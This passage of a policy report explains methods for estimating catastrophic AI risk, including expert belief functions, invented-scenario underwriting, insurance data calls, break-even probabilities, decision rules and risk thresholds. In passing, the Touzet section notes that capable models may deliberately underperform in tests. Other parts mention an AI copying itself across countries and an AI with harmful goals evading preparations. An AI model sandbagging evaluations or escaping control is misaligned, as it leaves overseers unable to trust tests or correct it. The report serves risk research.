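| Expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert with almost total ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.997 |

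Two experts could both answer "25 per cent" in a survey, even if one has strong evidence on both sides and considers a catastrophe fairly unlikely, while the other has almost no evidence and cannot rule anything out. A policymaker might respond to the first by buying safeguards and to the second by paying for research.

Lohn also shows that the two groups in the 2023 study could have had the same Belief. If the sceptics' opinion was [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's was [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], in the order C, N and I, their probabilities would be 0.1 per cent and 25 per cent. They would agree on the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they did not know. Lohn does not think the groups meant this, since they gave different arguments for a catastrophe, but the organisers never asked the question that would settle it.

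His formula for probability is somewhat suspect when ignorance is high, because it assumes that the unknown part resembles the known part. That assumption is reasonable for a die with three visible sides, but in the ignorant expert's case it extends a pattern found in the known 0.4 per cent to the other 99.6 per cent. An analyst who instead split the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe would get a probability of about 50 per cent from the same opinion.

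Combining experts' estimates is harder still. Suppose one expert is 15 per cent certain of a catastrophe and another is 20 per cent certain. If both are undecided about the rest, Lohn calculates a combined Belief of 32 per cent, because each adds evidence for a catastrophe and neither offers any against it. If both instead assign the rest to no catastrophe occurring, a common method called Dempster's rule gives 4.2 per cent, because it keeps only the cases where the experts agree, and they agree far more often that no catastrophe will occur. Both calculations treat the experts as independent sources, which is doubtful if they have read the same papers. Lohn suggests another method for that case, similar to averaging, whose result lies between the two estimates.

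Lohn admits that the choice between such rules can lead to strange results, and that experts may be no better at judging Belief and Plausibility than probability. His practical proposal, which doesn't require this mathematics, is that policymakers keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, but also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and that it will not. He expects the answers to show large areas of ignorance, and thinks that high Plausibility may prompt governments to act more aggressively. Yet Plausibility is close to 1 for any disaster that nobody has studied, so a government that acted on it alone would have no way to choose between such disasters.

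## Methods that join assumed events to probabilities

Conditional severity analysis describes an event in detail but doesn't show how likely it is, and PRA assigns probabilities only to events that someone has already listed. Two recent methods are meant to address both weaknesses. In dark speculation, one group of people invents catastrophes and another estimates their likelihood and the losses they would cause. The layered approach requires firm guarantees against the worst events and uses probabilities for the rest.

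### Dark speculation

The Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three co-authors set out the first design in *Dark Speculation*. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Nobody can estimate the probability of the third kind, so the aim is to imagine more of them.

An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, writes a detailed scenario of one catastrophe. It sends the scenario to a group of underwriters, who decide which risks an insurance company accepts and at what price. The underwriters estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost. They also keep revising their estimates for events that have happened. The agency combines these estimates into an updated estimate of the risk, publishes it with the scenario, and starts on the next scenario.

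Each scenario has to specify who acts, what they do and in what order. It should also contain a turning point, where a different action would have prevented the disaster. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent, makes it in a laboratory and spreads it through 20 New York subway cars that then carry 5,000 people. Possible countermeasures include monitoring what users ask the model, checking laboratories and warning passengers. Underwriters can price the scenario with and without these countermeasures.

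The loss model comes from insurance. If N catastrophes of one kind happen over a period and each causes a loss Z, the total loss is:

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Both the number of catastrophes and the size of each loss are uncertain. If such catastrophes happen λ times a year on average, and the average loss is ξ, then:

Expected loss per year = λ × ξ

Conditional severity analysis studies the distribution of losses once an event has occurred, and PRA adds the event's frequency, λ. If underwriters expect a certain kind of cyberattack once in 50 years, at an average cost of $20 billion, the expected loss is 0.02 × $20 billion, or $400 million a year.

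The full model has another term for losses that build up gradually, but dark speculation omits it by design. The method therefore suits sudden disasters better than passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions little by little.

### The Lucretius problem

Analysts invent events partly because records are a poor guide to how bad things can get. The writer Nassim Taleb uses the term "Lucretius problem", after the Roman poet, for the habit of treating the worst past event as the worst possible one.

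The mistake matters even if the climate and the river stay the same. Suppose a town has recorded each year's highest flood for the last 50 years. The highest flood of the next 50 years has an even chance of breaking the record, because the highest flood of the full 100 years is equally likely to fall in either half. A flood wall built to the old record would then have an even chance of being too low.

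With AI, conditions are also changing. *Dark Speculation* points out that the worst possible loss may grow over time, and that losses just short of the worst may become more common as attackers learn. Inventing scenarios helps because they need no precedent. But people tend to invent things that resemble what they have already seen, as the paper acknowledges, so the past can still limit which scenarios they consider. The paper recommends using varied teams of writers and auditing how they choose their subjects.

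### What the formal analysis proves

The paper compares the process with an analyst who does not speculate systematically. She notices each imagined risk only with some probability π, so on average her estimate differs from the underwriters' by:

(π − 1) × λ × ξ

If she has a one-in-four chance of considering the cyberattack, her average estimate is $100 million a year, $300 million below the underwriters' estimate. She also understates how widely annual losses vary. If every attack costs exactly $20 billion, the standard deviation of annual losses is about $2.8 billion by the underwriters' figures and $1.4 billion by hers. Another result is that speculation helps most in the early rounds and when other analysts are slow to notice new dangers.

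However, the formula measures her error against the underwriters' estimate, not the true expected loss. If the true figure were $20 million a year, an analyst who had never thought of the attack would be $20 million too low, while the underwriters would be $380 million too high. The paper allows for errors in the estimated losses but assumes that they average out to zero. Its claim that even biased speculation is better than none is too strong, because speculation can reveal a missing risk and still make the total less accurate.

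Carpenter and his co-authors know that a frightening story could lead to an inflated estimate, and that a regulator might ban or delay AI because of it. Their main protection is to keep the writers and the underwriters apart, so that nobody judges the plausibility of their own story. This works if the underwriters are sceptical, but underwriters who share the writers' fears could still inflate the estimate.

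Such a mistake distorts the results most early on, when a category of risk has few scenarios, because the model averages the estimates within each category. If four scenarios have an expected loss of $1 billion a year each and a fifth has an inflated estimate of $50 billion, the average is $10.8 billion. With 49 of the $1 billion scenarios instead of four, the average would be about $2 billion.

Another difficulty is deciding which scenarios to average. Averaging the expected losses from two stories about attacks on banks makes sense if they are versions of the same risk, but if they are separate risks, the agency should add the losses. Ten scenarios with expected losses of $1 billion a year each could mean a total of $1 billion or $10 billion. The model adds losses across categories, so the total depends on how the agency groups scenarios into categories.

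The agency also has to decide when to stop adding scenarios. The paper's rule is to continue as long as the better estimates and new countermeasures from the next scenario are worth more than the work of writing and assessing it. Their value is hard to judge before anyone has thought of the scenario.

Publishing the scenarios also has risks. Terrorists could learn from them, and an AI system with harmful goals could choose actions that people hadn't prepared for. The paper therefore suggests keeping some scenarios private, although that would make it harder for outsiders to check or improve them.

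### How American insurers price imaginary attacks

Part of this process already exists in American terrorism insurance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American insurers stopped covering terrorism. A 2002 law required them to offer cover again, and in return the government promised to share very large losses. As part of the programme, officials describe a hypothetical terrorist attack each year and ask insurers how much it would cost them.

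Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose a similar exercise for AI. They argue that war games about AI seldom produce systematic estimates of losses, whereas insurers routinely make such estimates and have the staff and computing power to do so. The government can also compel insurers to take part. More than 700 companies were expected to answer the terrorism survey in 2017, compared with 57 in a Lloyd's exercise in 2023. The whole terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

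The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), the form for the latest exercise, describes a scenario in which terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over a cluster of data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, and attack a large cloud-computing provider at the same time. Officials specify the physical damage in advance. For example, property within 100 metres of the explosion is a total loss, and 40 per cent of the insured workers in the affected area die. The cloud service comes back in four equal stages, after 18, 36, 72 and 168 hours.

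Each insurer works out which of its customers would have a claim. It then divides the loss among those customers, itself, its reinsurers and the government. The U.S. Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026) exempts small insurers from these questions.

The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives insured losses of about $14.6 billion for the Ashburn attack, almost 10 times the $1.5 billion for the previous year's imaginary attack in Newark, New Jersey. Nearly $13 billion of the Ashburn total came from the cloud failure, so an analyst who had looked only at the explosion would have missed most of the loss.

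The cloud figure may be too high for the attack described. Officials told each insurer to assume the failure of whichever provider would cost it most, which is a sensible way to test each insurer. But if one insurer chose Amazon and another chose Microsoft, the total combines losses from two different failures, so it is a poor estimate of the cost of a single event.

The total understates the loss to society as a whole. It leaves out uninsured losses, and officials told insurers to ignore legal liability and regulatory fines. The U.S. Treasury cites estimates that the WannaCry computer worm of 2017 caused $4 billion in economic losses, of which insurers covered $60 million, or 1.5 per cent. An insurers' estimate for an engineered pandemic could likewise leave out most of the harm.

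Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI catastrophe might be global and might set off others, while the terrorism scenarios are local. But they argue that a cyberattack or a biological attack would cause kinds of damage that insurers already know, whether or not the attackers used AI. This argument is good for estimating the cost of misuse but much weaker for loss of control, because no insurer has paid claims for anything similar.

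FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, raises another difficulty. The government designed the terrorism programme to restore cover that insurers had withdrawn, whereas insurers already sell cyber cover and worry that one incident could bring claims from many customers at once. AI risk has both problems. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers are retreating from it, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that reliance on a few model developers could cause many losses at once.

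### Where an invented event gets its probability

In the terrorism exercise, officials ask insurers to estimate what the Ashburn attack would cost but not its probability, which is the hardest number to find. The exercise is therefore a form of conditional severity analysis. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. The existing exercise does not test that claim, because nobody in it assigns the weights.

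The U.S. Treasury uses a separate computer model to estimate probabilities for cyberattacks. For a self-spreading ransomware attack on a common operating system, the model estimates average insured losses of $239 million a year. In any one year, it gives a 1 per cent chance of losses above $3.3 billion and a 0.1 per cent chance of losses above $49 billion. The analysts ran 10,000 simulations, but someone still has to supply the rate at which terrorists will try such an attack, because repeating the simulation adds no evidence about it.

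In dark speculation, underwriters estimate the probability, so this step is a form of expert elicitation. They have practice and a financial reason to be accurate, but little evidence to work with. EconoFact reports that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents to predict large losses. CSIS proposes a federal database of such incidents. This would help underwriters estimate the likelihood of frequent, smaller failures, and perhaps of early steps towards larger ones, but it could not show directly how often an unprecedented catastrophe occurs.

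Bond markets might provide another estimate. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* discusses catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return, but investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. If investors would lose everything in the disaster and accept 6 percentage points a year more than on a safe bond, they are acting as if the disaster's annual chance is at most about 6 per cent. Their real estimate is probably lower, because they also want a reward for taking the risk. But investors have the same scarce evidence as everyone else, and bond prices cannot reflect the chance of a disaster after which nobody could pay or collect.

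A subtler problem is deciding which event the probability belongs to. The chance of an attack exactly like the one in Ashburn, with the same plane at the same hour, is practically zero. Underwriters therefore have to estimate the frequency of a wider class of similar attacks, and the result depends heavily on how wide they make it. The frequencies and the $6 billion average below are invented:

| What the underwriter estimates | Frequency | Loss | Expected loss per year |
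|---|---|---|---|
| A plane attack on this cluster together with a cloud failure | Once in 20,000 years | $14.6 billion | $0.7 million |
| Any terrorist attack that disables a large cloud provider for days | Once in 200 years | $6 billion on average | $30 million |
| The wider frequency with the Ashburn loss | Once in 200 years | $14.6 billion | $73 million |

The first two rows are consistent, though they describe different risks. The third is a mistake because it combines the frequency of a broad class of events with the loss from a particularly severe event in that class. An agency makes this mistake more likely when it sends out one vivid story and asks for two numbers. It could avoid the problem by defining the class first and asking for the spread of losses within it.

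When nobody can defend an estimate of an event's frequency, analysts can still use the estimated loss to calculate how likely the event would have to be for a safeguard to be worth its cost. This is called break-even analysis.

### Guarantees for some events, probabilities for the rest

Touzet and colleagues combine the two methods differently. They compare five fields and find that each uses both deterministic analysis, which checks a system against fixed events without estimating their likelihood, and probabilistic analysis:

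| Field | Check against a fixed event or standard | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must survive listed accidents, such as a burst coolant pipe, even if a safety system also fails | Estimates of core damage, releases and harm to the public |
| Civil aviation | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Ratings of other hazards by likelihood and severity |
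| Finance | Banks must withstand a prescribed recession | Estimates of the chance of large losses |
| Submarines | Engineers must produce verifiable evidence that the hull will stay watertight | Mainly for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |
| Cybersecurity | Analysts score software flaws by severity, largely ignoring the chance of an attack | Simulations of annual losses |

Cybersecurity fits the pattern least well, because a severity score provides no guarantee. In the other four fields, a favourable probability does not make up for a failed check. For example, an aircraft maker must still run the engine test even if it can show that engines rarely fail.

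Touzet and colleagues want the same for advanced AI. They hold that some harms are so severe that their probability "must be zero", and that developers should have to prove that their systems cannot cause these harms. Like conditional severity analysis, this first layer starts from a chosen event, ignores its likelihood and describes the damage, but it also requires the system to pass a test. For other risks, they suggest a second layer, which is PRA. Developers would estimate probability and harm, independent experts would audit the estimates, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

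Nobody can yet provide the proofs. A general-purpose model can behave in too many ways for engineers to list every accident it must survive, and it may find ways around a rule that looked secure. Developers also cannot cause a real loss of control as a test. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for urgent research on AI systems that engineers can mathematically prove safe, and on ways to understand how existing models reach their decisions. They add that estimates may become less reliable at about the point where guarantees become necessary, because very capable models may deliberately do badly in tests.

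Even a successful proof would not make the probability zero, because its assumptions about the hardware, the users or the outside world could be wrong. The other industries do not promise zero probability either. The US Navy's submarine programme aims for "maximum reasonable assurance", and a reactor that survives every accident on its list can still fail in a way that is not listed. The requirement makes more sense as a rule that no expected benefit can compensate for failing to protect against certain events.

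Someone then has to choose those events. Severity alone would not narrow the list enough, and limiting it to credible events, as nuclear regulators do, means judging likelihood again. Touzet and colleagues leave society's tolerance for risk to policymakers and democratic debate. There is also a practical reason for this, since a company writing its own list would be tempted to omit events it could not rule out.

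Touzet and colleagues do not settle the harder decision of whether a regulator should enforce the first layer strictly or waive it until proofs exist. Strict enforcement would mean refusing every general-purpose model that could contribute to a listed event, which might amount to banning the most capable ones, but a regulator who waived the layer would be relying on probabilities for the events where the evidence is weakest.

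Some guarantees are possible without proving anything about the AI model. Idaho National Laboratory's mechanical cut-off, for example, works equally well against a criminal, a faulty program or an AI system. Regulators could require such protection now for power stations and other equipment with known physical limits. An equivalent would be much harder to find for a pathogen that spreads from person to person, or for an AI system that has copied itself to computers in many countries.

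## How each method ranks safeguards

To protect people against an engineered pathogen, a company that sells synthetic DNA can check who is ordering it, and a health ministry can stockpile vaccines. The check is a preventive safeguard, and the stockpile is a mitigating one, which reduces the harm once the event has begun. An analyst using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can value both safeguards, but an analyst who assumes the event occurs can value only the stockpile.

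### The harm a safeguard averts

If an event has a yearly probability p and a severity S, its expected harm is pS. Suppose that a safeguard cuts the probability by a share a and the severity by a share b. The expected harm falls to p(1 − a) × S(1 − b), so the safeguard averts:

Harm averted per year = pS[1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)]

A safeguard that halves both the probability and the severity of an attack averts 75 per cent of the expected harm. Halving the probability averts 50 per cent, and halving the severity averts another 25 per cent, because it reduces harm only in the attacks that still happen.

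In conditional severity analysis, the event has already happened, so no safeguard can make it less likely. Only the cut in severity is left:

Harm averted, given the event = bS

The pathogen on the health ministry's list would kill a million people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being released each year. Suppose that the check on DNA orders would stop 60 per cent of attacks and the stockpile would cut deaths by 30 per cent (both figures are invented). If the analyst assumes the attack happens, the stockpile saves 300,000 lives and the check saves none. In PRA, the check prevents 60 expected deaths a year and the stockpile prevents 30. A ministry that used only the conditional figures would therefore buy the less effective safeguard.

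Conditional severity analysis can therefore identify which event would be worst, and so which one the ministry would most like to prevent. The analyst cannot use it to calculate the value of prevention, which is apS per year, because it leaves a and p unestimated.

To compare safeguards against a single event, she needs only the shares a and b, not p. The check averts twice as much harm as the stockpile whether the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, because both safeguards reduce the same expected harm, pS. Testers could get some evidence about a by placing suspicious orders under false names and counting how many the check catches. The check would probably stop a smaller share of attacks than of test orders, because an attacker turned away by one company can try another.

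Whether a safeguard counts as prevention or mitigation also depends on the point at which the analyst starts. If she assumes only that criminals have broken into the hospital network, she can value the on-site backups because they can still limit the damage. They have no value in an analysis that starts with the hospitals shut down, because by then they have failed. Starting earlier brings more safeguards into the analysis, but she then has to estimate how often each later defence would hold, which means building an event tree.

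### When the worse event should come first

Comparing safeguards against *different* events does require some knowledge of probability, though often less than a full estimate. Suppose that event 1 is worse than event 2, and that the ministry can afford one of two safeguards. They cost the same, and each would avert the same share of the expected harm from its event. The ministry should deal with the worse event first if p₁S₁ is greater than p₂S₂, which is the same as:

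p₂ / p₁ < S₁ / S₂

The worse event comes first unless the milder one is more likely by a factor greater than the ratio of their severities. If one event would kill a million people and the other a thousand, the milder one comes first only if it is more than 1,000 times as likely. The table applies this rule to two sets of invented probabilities.

| | Ranking by severity survives | Ranking by severity may fail |
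|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the event that kills 1,000,000 | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Yearly chance of the event that kills 1,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| How many times as likely the milder event is | 5 to 500 | 10 to 100,000 |
| Expected deaths per year, worse event | 200 to 2,000 | 1 to 1,000 |
| Expected deaths per year, milder event | 10 to 100 | 10 to 100 |

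In the middle column, the analyst is unsure of both probabilities by a factor of ten, but this doesn't change which event ranks first. Even if she uses her lowest probability for the worse event and her highest for the milder one, the worse event has twice the expected deaths. In the right-hand column, either event could deserve priority, so she has to narrow the range for the worse event before she can rank them.

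The severities in this rule have to be averages over all versions of each event. If the first event kills a million people in the worst case but 20,000 on average, the ratio falls from 1,000 to 20, and the ranking in the middle column is no longer reliable. This is a serious problem for analysts who study only worst cases.

The assumption that the safeguards are equally effective matters just as much. If the safeguard against the worse event averts 10 per cent of the harm and the one against the milder event averts 50 per cent, the latter ranks first once the milder event is more than 200 times as likely as the worse one. At the unfavourable end of the middle column, the safeguard against the worse event would then avert 20 expected deaths a year and the other would avert 50.

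For the largest catastrophes, the ranking of safeguards may depend only on how effective they are. Human extinction would kill about eight billion people, so by this rule it outranks an attack that kills a thousand unless the attack is eight million times as likely. Few of the disagreements about probability in the surveys described earlier come near that factor. But nobody can test whether a safeguard would prevent extinction, whereas engineers can test a hospital's backups every month.

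### The break-even probability

A ministry considering one safeguard can ask how likely the event would have to be for the safeguard to be worth its cost. In *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014), the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein recommends this kind of reasoning for American government agencies. He says an agency that cannot quantify a benefit should work out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost.

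Suppose that a safeguard costs C per year and averts a share r of a loss L. The share r covers prevention and mitigation together, so it equals 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The safeguard pays for itself if p × r × L is greater than C. The break-even probability is therefore:

p* = C / (r × L)

A safeguard that costs $100 million a year and halves a loss of $1 trillion has a break-even probability of $100 million / $500 billion, or 1 in 5,000 per year. A government that puts the annual chance of the event somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50 can buy the safeguard without settling on a figure. If its range runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the calculation doesn't settle whether to buy the safeguard, but it shows that the question to investigate is whether the chance is above 1 in 5,000.

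Sunstein gives a similar example in *‘We simply do not know’* (2024), an essay on decisions without probabilities. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, an agency should go ahead even if it does not know which figure in that range is most likely. The same reasoning can count against regulation. If a new technology would cost society $500 million and bring benefits of at least $600 million, banning it would be a mistake. Sunstein notes that break-even analysis fails when the range is so wide that it includes both trivial and enormous values.

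The break-even point moves in proportion to each input:

| Loss | Share averted | Break-even probability, at $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 50 per cent | 1 in 500 |
| $1 trillion | 50 per cent | 1 in 5,000 |
| $1 trillion | 5 per cent | 1 in 500 |
| $10 trillion | 50 per cent | 1 in 50,000 |

The break-even probability also rises with every safeguard already in place. If a first safeguard halves the trillion-dollar loss, a second that halves what remains averts only $250 billion, so its break-even probability is 1 in 2,500. The tenth such safeguard would be worth its cost only if the event had a yearly chance of at least about 1 in 10. An advocate who calculates each proposal's break-even point as if no other safeguard existed will make a long list of proposals look like better value than it is.

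When the possible loss is very large, the method rules out few safeguards. The AIRO forecasts, which come from AI models, give a 0.01 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within 12 months. If a government values each of 800 million lives at $1 million, the loss is $800 trillion, and the same safeguard breaks even at a probability of 1 in 4 million. The forecast probability is 400 times as high. At that probability, the safeguard would pay for itself even if it averted only one 800th of the loss.

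This result worried Narayanan and Kapoor, who warned that a small probability of an enormous harm can justify almost any precaution. The calculation is correct, but it moves the uncertainty from p to r. Nobody can tell whether an untested safeguard averts one 800th of a catastrophe, averts nothing, or makes matters slightly worse. Its advocates therefore need to defend its effectiveness as carefully as they defend the forecast.

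### Four rules for the same decision

Multiplying probability by harm is only one way to choose. Suppose a government is deciding whether to release a new AI model that would add $300 billion a year to the economy (all figures are invented). A successful terrorist attack using the model would cause $1 trillion in damage. The government can release the model as it is, release it with the $100 million safeguard that halves the damage, or withhold it. The table shows the net result for the year, in billions of dollars.

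| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Release as it is | 300 | −700 |
| Release with the safeguard | 299.9 | −200.1 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

A government that follows expected value picks the option with the best average result. A government that follows maximin picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Minimax regret means choosing the option that could leave the government least far behind the best choice it could have made. The risk threshold in this example is $1 billion of expected damage a year. The four rules lead to different decisions:

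| Yearly chance of an attack | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Release as it is | Add the safeguard | Add the safeguard |
| Maximin | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| Minimax regret | Add the safeguard | Add the safeguard | Add the safeguard |
| Risk threshold | Release as it is (allowed) | Release as it is (allowed) | Withhold |

Under the expected-value rule, the government adds the safeguard once the chance of an attack exceeds the break-even point of 1 in 5,000, and withholds the model only if the chance exceeds about 60 per cent. The rule fails when nobody can say where in that range the chance lies. It also treats a loss as an average, although a country that suffers a trillion-dollar attack in its first year cannot spread the damage over the next 10,000 years.

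When probabilities are missing, some people treat all the outcomes as equally likely. Sunstein calls this essentially arbitrary. In the example, an attack is one of two outcomes, so it has a 50 per cent chance and the government should add the safeguard. If an official divides "attack" into "biological attack" and "cyber attack", there are three outcomes and the chance of an attack rises to 67 per cent. The government should then withhold the model, although only the wording of the list has changed.

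### Maximin and the worst case

Maximin is the natural rule for someone who has done only conditional severity analysis, because it needs severities but not probabilities. Under maximin, the government in the example withholds the model even if the chance of an attack is one in a billion. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein says the rule is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to reduce people's well-being, but he has also tried to work out when it makes sense.

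*'We simply do not know'* starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin reasonable when three conditions hold together. The chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options almost impossible to accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions and illustrated it with two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Without probabilities, most people would take the second gamble, because the extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot.

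The government's decision about the AI model meets Rawls's first and third conditions but not the second, because withholding the model costs $300 billion a year. Sunstein raises the same objection about AI in general, since eliminating its worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Maximin is sensible when avoiding the worst case sacrifices almost nothing, but it is then also rather trivial, since nobody needs a theory to make that choice.

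Economists have objected that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes probabilities the chooser does not have. However, he accepts that it has force when the chooser knows a range, such as a 0.02 to 0.05 per cent chance of disaster. He also thinks that complete ignorance of probabilities is rare in regulation. Maximin therefore applies to few cases, but he thinks some exist, possibly including new technologies and the early stages of a pandemic.

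Maximin also works badly for a government that faces many dangers at once. Sunstein imagines a society facing up to a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and other extremely bad hazards that are up to 90 per cent likely. If the society spends whatever it takes to eliminate even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the hazards it can confidently expect.

The rule can lead to opposite choices, depending on whose worst case the analyst considers. In the example, withholding the model has no bad outcome. But suppose that defenders could have used the model to find and repair flaws in hospital software, and that without it an attacker using another company's model does $1 trillion of damage. Withholding then has the worst outcome of the three options, and under maximin the government should release the model with the safeguard. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*,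 Sunstein (2003) made this point about strong forms of precaution in general. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against taking risks forbids every option.

Supporters of maximin try to limit it to serious possibilities. Gardiner applies it only to "realistic" outcomes, and a Lawfare article defending a maximin strategy for AI reserves it for a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophic harm. These limits are sensible, but they reintroduce a rough judgement of probability.

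Sunstein advises asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much the government would lose by avoiding it. The government can often answer both questions without probabilities. If allowing a technology would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst, a ban would satisfy maximin but make little sense, because the country can easily afford to lose $10 million. Where the worst case is a catastrophe and waiting for more information would be imprudent, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, and he includes AI among his examples. He is therefore closer to precaution than his remark about a terrible idea suggests.

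### Minimax regret and the options on the list

Minimax regret also works without probabilities, but it takes lost benefits into account. Regret is the difference between what the government got and the best it could have got in the circumstances. If there is no attack, the best choice was to release the model as it is. If there is one, the best choice was to withhold it. The regrets, in billions of dollars, are:

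| | No attack | Attack | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release as it is | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| Release with the safeguard | 0.1 | 200.1 | 200.1 |
| Withhold | 300 | 0 | 300 |

The safeguard has the smallest maximum, so the government adds it. This matches the decision under expected value over most of the range of probabilities, but the decision stays the same even when an attack is too unlikely to justify the cost. If the chance of an attack were one in a billion, the government would still spend $100 million a year to avert $500 of expected damage.

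A stranger problem is that an option the government rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose an official adds a fourth option, rushing out a much more powerful model, which would earn $1,100 billion in a year without an attack and lose $1,400 billion in a year with one. The government would reject it because its regret after an attack would be $1,400 billion. But its large possible gain raises the regret of every other option in a year without an attack. The largest regret is now $800 billion for releasing the original model as it is and $800.1 billion for releasing it with the safeguard. The government therefore drops the safeguard, saving $100 million but accepting $500 billion more damage if an attack occurs.

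A company or agency that controls the list of options could exploit this by adding a reckless option to change the ranking. Minimax regret is therefore more useful for checking a decision than for making it. A large regret in one column shows the government where an option would do much worse than the best alternative.

### Risk thresholds

With a risk threshold, the government sets the limit before it knows the estimate. In the example, the limit is $1 billion a year. The model meets it without the safeguard if the chance of an attack is no more than 1 in 1,000, and with the safeguard if the chance is no more than 1 in 500. If the chance is higher than 1 in 500, the government has to withhold the model.

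The example shows two weaknesses of the limit. When the chance of an attack is 1 in 2,000, the limit allows release without the safeguard, even though the safeguard would cost $100 million and reduce expected damage by $250 million. When the chance is 1 in 100, expected damage is still $5 billion with the safeguard, so the limit blocks release and the government gives up a model worth $300 billion a year.

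Many industries deal with the first weakness by using two limits. Above the higher one, the risk is unacceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth, a principle known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that for British nuclear plants, the yearly chance that a plant kills a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

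To avoid the second weakness, regulators have to consider benefits when they set the limit. Koessler and her colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI note that a regulator can set a looser limit for a more beneficial technology. On that view, the invented limit of $1 billion was probably too strict for a model worth $300 billion. But somebody has to decide how much expected damage the benefits justify, and that decision depends on values as well as evidence.

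Koessler and colleagues report that regulators' limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries. Most regulators seem to have copied a figure from elsewhere, and few have systematically compared costs and benefits.

Some also make the limit stricter as the possible harm grows. The Dutch nuclear rule limits the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people to 1 in 100,000, divided by N². The limit is therefore 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths (N = 1) and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths (N = 100). The larger accident kills 100 times as many people, but its limit is 10,000 times lower, so the rule allows it only one hundredth of the expected deaths. If a regulator applied the same formula to an AI-assisted attack that killed a million people, the limit would be 1 in 10¹⁵ per year. No developer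 could show that a system met this limit, because the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would be far larger than the limit.

Estimates and limits have to be reasonably precise to be useful together. American regulators require operators to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, according to Behrens and Özcan in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. The Reactor Safety Study's estimate for a meltdown, 1 in 20,000, is within that limit. But the study's reviewers could not say whether the estimate was too high or too low, and if the true figure was more than twice the estimate, the reactors would have exceeded the limit.

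### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Because estimates of AI risk are even less certain, Koessler and colleagues want companies to rely more on capability thresholds than on risk thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. Testers can measure a model's abilities much more reliably than anyone can estimate the harm it will cause.

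Capability thresholds are hard to set. When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, companies mostly asked whether an ability *could* lead to large-scale harm and gave less attention to how likely that was. This is conditional severity analysis applied to a model's abilities. It can produce thresholds that are too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model, or society may have strengthened its defences. Without a common measure, a company could also unknowingly set thresholds that allow far more risk from cyber abilities than from biological ones.

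They propose letting risk thresholds inform capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, then builds a risk model of how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and finally finds the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is 10 extra expected deaths a year. The risk model gives 2 deaths for an AI model that can solve 40 per cent of a set of biology tasks, 8 for one that solves 60 per cent and 30 for one that solves 80 per cent. The company could set its capability threshold at 60 per cent and would have to add safeguards above that. If these cut the risk by four-fifths, the most capable of the three AI models would cause 6 expected deaths a year and meet the limit.

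Any error in the risk model carries over to the threshold. If all the estimates in this example were five times too low, the AI model at the 60 per cent threshold would cause 40 expected deaths a year, and the most capable one would cause 30 even with its safeguards. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues say that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds and release decisions but not determine them. A company with good reason to distrust its risk estimates might keep a capability threshold that those estimates count against. Or a company that exceeds a risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, without automatically having to stop the release.

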